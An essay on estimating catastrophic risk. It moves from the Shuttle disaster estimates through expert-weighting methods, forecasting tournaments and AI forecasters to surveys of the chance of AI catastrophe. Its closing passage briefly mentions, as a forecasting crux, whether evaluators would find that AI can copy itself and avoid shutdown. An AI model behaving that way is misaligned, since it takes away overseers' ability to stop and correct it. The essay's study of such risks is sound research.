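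The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the January 1986 breakup of the Shuttle *Challenger*, which killed its crew of seven. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly one in 100 per flight, while managers put it at one in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

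The estimates for the main engines, which worked perfectly on *Challenger*'s last flight, were just as far apart. The manufacturer's engineers put the risk of failure at one in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at one in 300 and their managers at one in 100,000. Feynman based his own estimate on the test record, in which the engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three of the failures in the second half. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so his estimate was one in 500 per engine per mission, not counting the problems NASA already knew about.

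NASA's managers and engineers had both used judgment to estimate the Shuttle's risk, and both had expressed it as a number. NASA had defended its approach as "engineering judgment", in contrast to the numerical probabilities it used for uncrewed flights. Feynman asked why, then, the managers' judgment differed so much from the engineers'. He suspected that managers exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability, either for the public or for themselves.

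The safety officer at the launch range instead estimated the risk from the record of earlier rockets. Of nearly 2,900 flights with solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about one in 25. Feynman thought one in 50 was a fairer figure for a mature design, and that special care might bring it below one in 100. The Shuttle used two of these rockets as boosters, so the risk per flight was double. When asked for the same probability, NASA's experts had said one in 100,000 without doing any formal analysis.

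The Shuttle's engineers had data from 2,900 flights of similar rockets, and AI forecasters have nothing comparable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) therefore understates the difference when it argues that AI risk differs from the *Challenger* case only in degree. It bases this argument on the engineers' lack of large statistical trials, and it is right that nobody had flown the Shuttle thousands of times.

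NASA lost *Challenger* on the 25th flight and *Columbia* on the 113th, and retired the Shuttle in 2011 after 135 missions. These are the main estimates of the chance of losing one on a single flight:

| Estimate | Who made it | How |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA managers | Judgment |
| About 1 in 100 | Working engineers | Judgment |
| 1 in several thousand | Analysts before *Challenger* | Model that relied on NASA experts' opinions |
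| 1 in 78 (median) | Analysts for the Galileo launch, after *Challenger* | Model with uncertainty for each component |
| 1 in 76 to 1 in 230 | Analysts in 1995 | Fault and event trees |
| 1 in 12, for the first flight | NASA in 2011 | Model with hindsight |
| 2 in 135, or 1 in 68 | | Count of actual losses |

If the engineers' figure had been right for every flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been 39%. With the managers' figure, it would have been less than one in a million. So one group of experts did very well using unaided judgment, and another did very badly. Averaging the two groups' percentages would have given one in 200, which is reasonably close, but anybody who had trusted the managers because of their rank would have been wrong by a factor of more than a thousand.

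Models didn't help analysts before the *Challenger* accident, because NASA had told them to treat its experts' opinions as data. They put the experts' estimate of a one in 100,000 chance of booster failure into a formula and got an answer that was far too low. Later models did much better, but the people who built them already knew about *Challenger*. According to Paté-Cornell and Dillon, an analyst could have used the Shuttle's near misses to get a much higher and more accurate figure before the accident.

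Those models also helped to find dangers. In the early 1990s, analysts studying the tiles that protect the Shuttle from heat found that 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of the risk from tile failure. Part of this risk came from insulation breaking off the external fuel tank and hitting the tiles. In 2003, foam insulation from the tank punctured *Columbia*'s wing, and the damage destroyed the Shuttle on its way home. The foam hit a panel at the front edge of the wing, not a tile, but the analysts had identified the source of the debris a decade earlier.

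In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a NASA study, Hamlin (2011) used the latest model and 30 years of knowledge to calculate what the risk had been at each stage of the Shuttle programme. The risk barely changed over the first 25 flights, fell sharply after each accident and ended at almost a tenth of its original level. It sometimes rose, too. Benjamin and colleagues describe how NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam, to comply with a government directive, and more debris then hit the Shuttle, which raised the total risk by about 80%.

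According to a news report posted on collectSPACE, the analysis gave a one in nine chance of disaster on each of the first nine flights and one in ten on each of the next 16. Benjamin and colleagues reproduce a figure of one in 12 for the first flight. If the odds reported on collectSPACE were right, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing the 24 flights before *Challenger* without losing a Shuttle. Either it was lucky or the retrospective figures are somewhat too high. They are still much closer to the engineers' estimate than to the managers'.

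### Weighting experts by their accuracy on test questions

Some of NASA's experts were far better judges than others, and it would have been useful to know which before the accident. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for identifying the better judges in the 1980s and 1990s. He asks each expert about quantities whose true values he knows and they don't, such as unpublished measurements from their own field. For each quantity, experts give a low value that they think has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value, and a high value that they think has a 95% chance of being too high.

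For a well-calibrated expert, about 5% of the true values fall below the range, 45% in its lower half, 45% in its upper half and 5% above it. Cooke compares the actual shares s with these expected shares p over N questions:

2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

Cooke then gives each expert a calibration score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. On ten questions, an expert with one true value below the range, four in the lower half and five in the upper half scores about 0.68. An overconfident expert with three below, two in each half and three above scores about 0.002. He multiplies the calibration score by a measure of how narrow the ranges are, so that nobody can do well by giving very wide ones. The result is the expert's weight in the panel's combined forecast, but experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

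Robert Clemen objected in *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method* (2008) that Cooke's method had been tested on the same questions used to set the experts' weights. He removed one question at a time from 14 earlier studies, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in nine of the 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Cooke replied that the test was unfair because removing a question raises the weight of the experts who got it wrong.

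Abigail Colson and Cooke tried again in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), with 33 newer studies. They set the weights using 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. On a score that multiplies calibration by narrowness, Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 studies, compared with 32 when the same questions were used for both setting and testing. Their calibration was worse, at about three-quarters of the equal-weight score, but their combined ranges were about twice as informative. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the forecast is for, since someone preparing for a disaster may well prefer a wide range that contains the truth.

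Researchers could use Cooke's method for AI today by asking experts about next year's AI capabilities or incidents. This would probably identify the most overconfident experts, but it would not show that those who did best also know the chance of extinction. Predicting extinction differs much more from predicting next year's developments than one measurement of reactor safety differs from another.

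### When the calculation itself is wrong

Benjamin and colleagues tried to measure how much risk engineers typically miss by comparing the actual risk early in a programme with what a full analysis of the known dangers would have shown. The actual risk was about five times higher for the Shuttle just before *Challenger* and four to ten times higher for reactors. It was about three times higher for the American Atlas rocket and ten times higher for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers had built in a great hurry. There was almost no difference for Delta, which was based on an earlier rocket whose faults were already known.

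An engineer with a new design could therefore multiply the calculated risk by three to ten. But these multipliers come only from machines that failed repeatedly while people fixed the causes.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put the problem in general terms. A calculation provides the probability of a catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The probability that matters is:

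P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so you give it only a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and you think the risk would be one in 1,000 if it were wrong. The second part of the formula is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

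One in 1,000 is a low estimate of the chance that the report is wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many mistakes never lead to a retraction. Scientists also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded 15 because they had left out the reaction of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

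Their main case is particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York in 2000, physicists calculated that the chance of it producing a form of matter that would consume the Earth was below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%, which is more than a million times the risk estimate. The argument did have a gap. It relied partly on the Earth and Moon having survived natural cosmic rays, which is weaker evidence than it looks because a destroyed planet would have no observers. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had run for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion.

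So finding a flaw doesn't always raise the estimated risk. Ord and colleagues accept this, but reply that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. A bigger weakness of the formula is that its result depends heavily on P(X|not A), the risk if the argument fails, which nobody knows how to estimate. If you assume that the risk from a collider would be one in a trillion even if the argument for its safety failed, the correction almost disappears. Ord and colleagues think a figure that low would need its own argument.

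The best remedy for possible errors in a risk estimate is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. Physicists assessing the Large Hadron Collider gave three reasons why it would not create a dangerous black hole, each of which applies if the previous one fails. A single extreme number is much less reassuring. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on that assessment, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, and points out that the chance that such a figure is wrong is far larger than the figure itself.

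The correction works differently for the percentages that people give for AI:

| Stated risk | Chance the argument is wrong | Risk if it is wrong | Corrected risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9.99% |
| 10% | 1 in 2 | 1% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 1 in 2 | 50% | 30% |
| 99.99% | 1 in 100 | 50% | 99.49% |

Doubts about the reasoning behind Hinton's or Hubinger's figure are not in themselves a reason to lower it, because a small chance of error hardly changes an estimate of 10% and a large one can move it either way. The formula changes extreme estimates the most. Yampolskiy's 99.99% leaves humanity one chance in 10,000, and a 1% chance that his argument is wrong raises that to about one in 200.

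Holistic judgment may have an advantage here, because a person who says 10% can already have allowed for being wrong, whereas a fault tree includes only the failures that someone put in it. NASA's managers could also have allowed for being wrong, but they still said one in 100,000. Someone who multiplies the probabilities of a few steps and concludes that the risk from AI is one in a billion also has to estimate the chance that the calculation is wrong, and that estimate will determine nearly all of the final number.

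## Scored forecasts by experts, superforecasters, simple rules and AI models

NASA's managers and its working engineers each judged a single spacecraft, so the engineers' better estimate could have been luck. Psychologists who study forecasting avoid this problem by asking the same people many questions and waiting to see what happens. Philip Tetlock published the best-known early study in 2005. Over almost 20 years, he collected some 28,000 predictions from about 280 people whose work involved forecasting, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists.

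A typical question offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25% (Collins, *Expert Political Judgment*). Each expert divided ten points among the outcomes according to how likely each seemed. Tetlock compared the results with random guessing and with simple rules that always predicted more of the same.

*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than the simple rules. Formal statistical models did better than all three. Doctorates, professorships and Nobel Prizes added almost nothing to what an attentive reader of a good newspaper would know.

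How experts thought affected their accuracy. Those Tetlock called hedgehogs applied one big idea to everything and often called events certain or impossible. They did worse than random guessing. Those he called foxes used many ideas and were less sure of themselves. They did better than guessing and sometimes better than the simple rules, though not by much. This is a reason to be wary of anyone who derives near-certainty about AI from a single principle, whether they think catastrophe is inevitable or impossible.

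Tetlock's original study showed that experts struggled to beat specialists from other fields, and had trouble beating base rates on matters such as changes of leader. It had no evidence about forecasts more than five years ahead. People often sum up the study by saying that experts predict no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts, which *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) calls an exaggeration.

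Tetlock's experts, like Sarbin's counsellors, reached their numbers by holistic judgment. His study therefore adds to the evidence that rules predict better than judgment, but it is not evidence that stating forecasts in numbers works better than stating them in words.

### What words leave out

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean good odds. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* and measure how much accuracy forecasters lose when they give up exact percentages.

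Their data came from the Good Judgment Project, a team that Tetlock helped lead in a forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. Each year the project gave the title "superforecaster" to the most accurate 2% of its forecasters.

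Friedman and colleagues sorted the forecasts into categories, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, and recalculated the Brier scores. An analyst who writes only "we judge that this will happen" is in effect using two categories, below 50% and above it. A forecast of 5% then becomes 25%. If the event doesn't happen, the score goes from 0.0025 to 0.0625, which is 25 times worse. These are the average increases in error:

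| Categories | All forecasters | Untrained people working alone | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two ("we judge") | 31% | 15% | 562% |
| Three (low, medium and high confidence) | 12% | 6% | 236% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40% |
| Seven in the official 2015 guidelines | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6% |

Rounding the superforecasters' estimates to two categories raised their error on the median question by 142%. Their percentage increases are so large partly because their original errors were small. But even untrained people lost accuracy, so their exact numbers contained some information that rounding removed.

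The results for low probabilities are the most relevant to AI catastrophe. Rounding forecasts into seven equal categories turns everything from 0 to 14% into about 7%. On the median question, this made superforecasters' Brier scores for such forecasts 32% worse. For forecasters as a whole, it made Brier scores very slightly better and logarithmic scores 7.5% better. Treating an ordinary forecaster's 1% as "somewhere under 14%" may therefore lose no accuracy, but treating a superforecaster's 1% that way does.

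That holds for questions about the next few months. The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed, and Friedman and colleagues caution that they can't say whether precision helps over several years. They also didn't test whether people who think about likelihood in words from the start would forecast differently, since everyone in the tournament used percentages.

The Good Judgment Project won the tournament by using a rule that pooled many people's forecasts, gave more weight to forecasters with good records, and moved the result further from 50%.

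### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated again and could revise their numbers. The paper also reports that the organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030.

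By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. These covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives scores in standard deviations, which measure how widely the scores are spread. Someone one standard deviation above average does better than about 84% of people.

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the third percentile.

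But individual participants, though chosen for their skill or knowledge, failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the "no change" rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

### Why simple rules are hard to beat

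Part of the explanation lies in the questions. Many asked about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

Suppose a tournament asks about 20 independent events, each with a true probability of 3%. "No change" gives every event 0%. One forecaster somehow knows the true odds and says 3% each time, and another says 10%. These are their average Brier scores (lower is better):

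| Forecast | No event happens (54% chance) | One event happens (34% chance) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% ("no change") | 0 | 0.050 |
| 3% (the true probability) | 0.0009 | 0.048 |
| 10% | 0.010 | 0.050 |

A forecaster who knows the exact odds of a rare event will usually score worse than a rule that always predicts "no change", and only slightly better when the event does happen. On the logarithmic score, however, a single event would give the rule an infinite penalty, because the rule assigns it zero probability. The rule's good record on rare events is therefore weak evidence that nothing will happen, and it gives little support to the claim that the risk of an AI catastrophe is zero.

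Extending the trend works well for slow-changing variables for a different reason. If solar power's share of a country's electricity has grown by one percentage point a year for a decade, extending the line for two more years will probably give a nearly correct forecast. Adjusting it for recent news could make it much worse but can improve it only slightly.

Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about clean technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The machines removed 0.01 million.

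### Progress in AI

On AI, the same people made the opposite mistake. The table gives the average probability that each group put on what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Scores reached on MMLU, a test of many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Scores reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
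| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so they are closer to one test than to four. If they had been independent, the combined result would have been about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters', which would have been strong evidence that the experts understood AI better.

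Experts in both AI and climate technology expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. The experts were different people in each field, but people who choose to work on a technology may generally expect a lot from it. If so, another reason the AI experts were more accurate may be that their field happened to move fast.

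Later forecasts have mostly been too low as well. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, argued in March 2025 that human-level AI could well arrive by 2030. In October 2026 he reviewed forecasts by himself and others in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic.

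Some forecasts of AI progress were far too low. In August 2025, Todd joined a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute and predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most people's forecasts were lower. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also predicted that AI would reach 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, which was again well above the average forecast. AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

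Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, a famous group of open questions in mathematics, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

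Todd's tally is informal, and he chose what to include. Its timing also biases it slightly toward finding forecasts too low, because a forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low in April but can't prove too high until the year ends. One of Todd's own forecasts, a median of $225 billion for revenue, may still turn out to be far too high. But the misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are too big for timing to explain.

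Todd blames two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he set many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but AI stayed on the new one. He also overlooked that on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is as large as one from 10% to 20%. Extending the faster trend would have worked better than his adjustments, much as trend extrapolation did in the tournament. In early 2025, however, a forecaster had to judge which trend to extend.

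Forecasters did much better on AI's effects on society than on its test scores. Todd and most others expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. A catastrophe would require both powerful AI and a series of events outside the laboratory, so it isn't obvious that people who underestimated progress on test scores are also underestimating the risk of catastrophe.

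### Accuracy and beliefs about catastrophe

The tournament made it possible to check directly whether the participants who did best on the 38 resolved questions also shared a view of long-term risk. If they did, that would be a reason to trust their view. The experts had generally given higher estimates of risk than the superforecasters, so the result could have supported either side.

The Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant correlation between participants' accuracy on questions about the next two or three years and their beliefs about various risks to humanity by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero.

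This null result rules out a strong relationship between short-run accuracy and beliefs about risk, but not a modest one. With 169 people, a correlation must exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Luck also affects a score based on 38 questions. If half the variation in scores reflected skill and half luck, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs would appear as about 0.21, and one of 0.2 would appear as 0.14 and probably go undetected. The accuracy score covered hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI.

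Even so, these track records don't settle the argument. The superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk aren't grounds for dismissing high ones, because the superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts overall and were less accurate about AI. The experts did foresee more AI progress, but that doesn't justify dismissing low estimates, because the accurate forecasters did not tend to hold either view.

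More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The institute will also check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different beliefs about existential risk, which would be a better test than the first test.

### AI models as forecasters

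AI models can now take part in these contests. They cost little to run, can answer thousands of questions, and can be scored far more often than people can. This matters for AI risk because projects such as AIRO already publish AI-generated forecasts of catastrophe.

Karger, Bastani and colleagues created ForecastBench to compare AI forecasters on a standard set of questions. Half of the questions in each round come from data series such as share prices. The other half, called market questions, come from websites where people bet on events or forecast them. For these questions, the current market price or crowd forecast serves as a probability.

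In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. It found that the best was a system from the company Cassi AI that searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. This system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. Its overall score was close to theirs. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large 41% of the time. The institute said the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

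Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores dated from July 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although earlier experiments had found that teams do better. Newer AI systems also answered different questions from the humans, so the institute had to estimate statistically how the humans would have done. It had acknowledged that this estimate becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

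Good Judgment also suspected that AI models were copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price with each question, and GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. The company pointed to a Financial Times comparison on American interest rates as a better test. In that comparison, an AI system only matched the market. Superforecasters gave a 100% chance of a cut in September 2025, while the market price implied a little over 90%, and they were right. But on one question, that difference improves a Brier score by less than 0.01, so it is weak evidence of better judgment.

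*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined copying in much more detail, using 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. It compared each of 527 entries with the market. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 had done significantly worse than the market and none had done significantly better. Only the Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came close to doing significantly better. Each would have done so if it were the only entry tested, and other people had singled out both before Dominus did the analysis.

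Dominus describes the 442 as losing to the price they were shown, which is a little unfair because the scoring used the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days later. Still, about three-quarters of the entries on the public leaderboard did no better than someone who copied the price shown in the question. That is a poor result for most of them, although a score close to the market's doesn't prove that a system copied the price.

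Dominus also reports what happened when the institute gave its own basic models the same questions with and without the price. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored about 71. These models lacked the search tools and elaborate methods of the best entries, so the result may not apply to a system like Cassi's. But it is a warning about AI forecasts of catastrophe, for which there is no well-informed market price to start from. (A bet on human extinction can never pay the winner.)

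Metaculus, a forecasting website, has a more recent human comparison because it keeps recruiting people. Each season it compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team was behind by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap was down to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from a tie. Individual professionals still took the top four places, but only six of the top ten, compared with nine the season before.

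In the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest, a system from the company Preseen finished third in spring 2026. In August, with the summer Cup still under way, AI systems held first place and five of the top ten places. De Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that such contests are more like exhibition matches than strict tests. He thinks AI's main advantage is that it can do a week's research in half an hour, including reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and can find a historical base rate for almost every part of a forecast.

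The ForecastBench and Metaculus results are good evidence that the best AI systems now match very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes slightly further, saying that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best humans. He also reports that they have been less successful at forecasting AI progress. In summer 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. One such miss is weak evidence, since events with a 5% chance do happen, but it fits the earlier pattern. AI forecasters that rely on base rates have the same difficulty as people when the past is a poor guide.

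### Longer horizons and conditional questions

Most of this evidence comes from questions that resolved within three years, but most p(doom) figures cover longer periods. Tetlock said in a master class published by Edge (2015) that anyone forecasting on five-year questions found it very hard to do much better than chance, and that those who managed it did no better than simple extrapolation.

Tetlock and colleagues have since found an exception in a small set of old forecasts. Tetlock had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. By 2022, when the last of these periods ended, India, Pakistan and North Korea had done so.

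Averaged over the three periods, specialists in nuclear proliferation had a Brier score of 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. Using the overall frequency as the forecast for every country would have scored about 0.08. Specialists therefore had knowledge about events up to 25 years away. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, found that their lead over the others grew with the length of the forecast. But specialists scored 0.097 and others 0.092 on whether countries' borders would change, so expertise made no detectable difference there.

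The nuclear questions were probably fairly easy, because informed people already knew in 1988 which countries were working on a bomb, and the outcome depended on programmes that take decades. Tetlock and colleagues chose such slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. They also rescored the forecasts under different outcomes. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb by 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

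Another weakness of the study that matters for AI catastrophe is that it didn't distinguish between small probabilities. People answered in steps of ten percentage points and had to round anything below 5% down to zero, so 65% of all answers were zero. The specialists could tell which countries were likely to become nuclear powers, but nobody knows whether they could have told a 1% risk from a 4% one. In 1997 Tetlock also asked whether nuclear weapons would be used in combat within 100 years, which may not be settled until 2097.

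Long deadlines can also lead to arithmetic errors. If the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year, and each year is independent, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Tetlock and colleagues point out that people tend to underestimate how fast risk adds up. Someone who gives an AI catastrophe nearly the same probability by 2036 as by 2100 may believe that most of the danger comes before 2036, or may not have thought about the extra 64 years.

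Poor data has limited other attempts to measure long-range accuracy. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, looked for old long-range forecasts and found that many were too vague to score. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* tried to use records from forecasting websites but found too many confounding factors for a confident answer. For example, the questions people ask about the distant future may be easier than those they ask about next month. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls extending track records to long horizons an open problem and proposes regular tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. These would show who understands the near future of AI, but the 2022 tournament suggests that this may reveal little about who is right on extinction.

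Researchers know even less about conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a catastrophe if governments do not regulate AI. Policymakers need these forecasts, as does anyone who multiplies the probabilities of successive steps. But a conditional forecast can be scored only if the condition comes true. Alexander reports that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Experts he spoke to thought the models were still behind the best humans but expected them to improve gradually.

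Even a correct conditional forecast may not show whether one thing causes another. For example, if countries regulate AI because they have already seen serious accidents, catastrophe could be more likely in countries with regulation even though the regulation reduced the risk. The institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building a civilisation, to study whether AI forecasters can handle this problem. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it again many times to find the decision's true effect, which they can then compare with the forecasts.

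## What surveys and panels say about the chance of AI catastrophe

The best short-term forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed about the risk from AI, so researchers can't yet use track records to decide whose estimate to believe. Researchers have also asked thousands of AI specialists, several panels and hundreds of AI models about the risk. For outcomes on the scale of extinction, the groups' central estimates range from 0.12% to 20%. Almost all the individual answers are holistic judgments.

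### The 2022 tournament and the surveys of researchers

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, by Hadshar's count, and ended a month before ChatGPT appeared. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

Experts and superforecasters differed more about AI than about any other risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Their median estimates of the chance of extinction from any cause were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and biological risks, so part of each estimate may reflect a general sense of how fragile the world is.

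In 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. The main question, quoted in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The question set no deadline and included outcomes in which people are disempowered but survive. AI Impacts says it can't tell how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, though it sees some evidence that the share is low.

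Other surveys ask what to do about the risk. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That result doesn't give a probability of catastrophe, because one researcher might want to slow down at a risk of 1% and another to carry on at 10%. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of national security professionals, doesn't give one either. It found that 61% put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI.

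### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, examines why informed people disagree so much about the risk. In April and May 2023, 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

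The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Before the debate, the worried group's median was 25% and the sceptics' was 0.10%. After it, the same people's medians on the same question were 20% and 0.12%. People quote both pairs of figures, which can be mistaken for answers to different questions.

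Even this small convergence had little to do with the arguments. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because AI risk had received attention from policymakers and the public since the release of GPT-4.

Each side understood the other's arguments well enough to summarise them, and they agreed about much of the technology. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The two groups' original risk estimates had differed by more than a hundredfold. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included harms such as a halving of the population or very low well-being, the worried group's median was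 40% and the sceptics' was 30%.

The two groups disagreed partly about which reference class to use. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived.

The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

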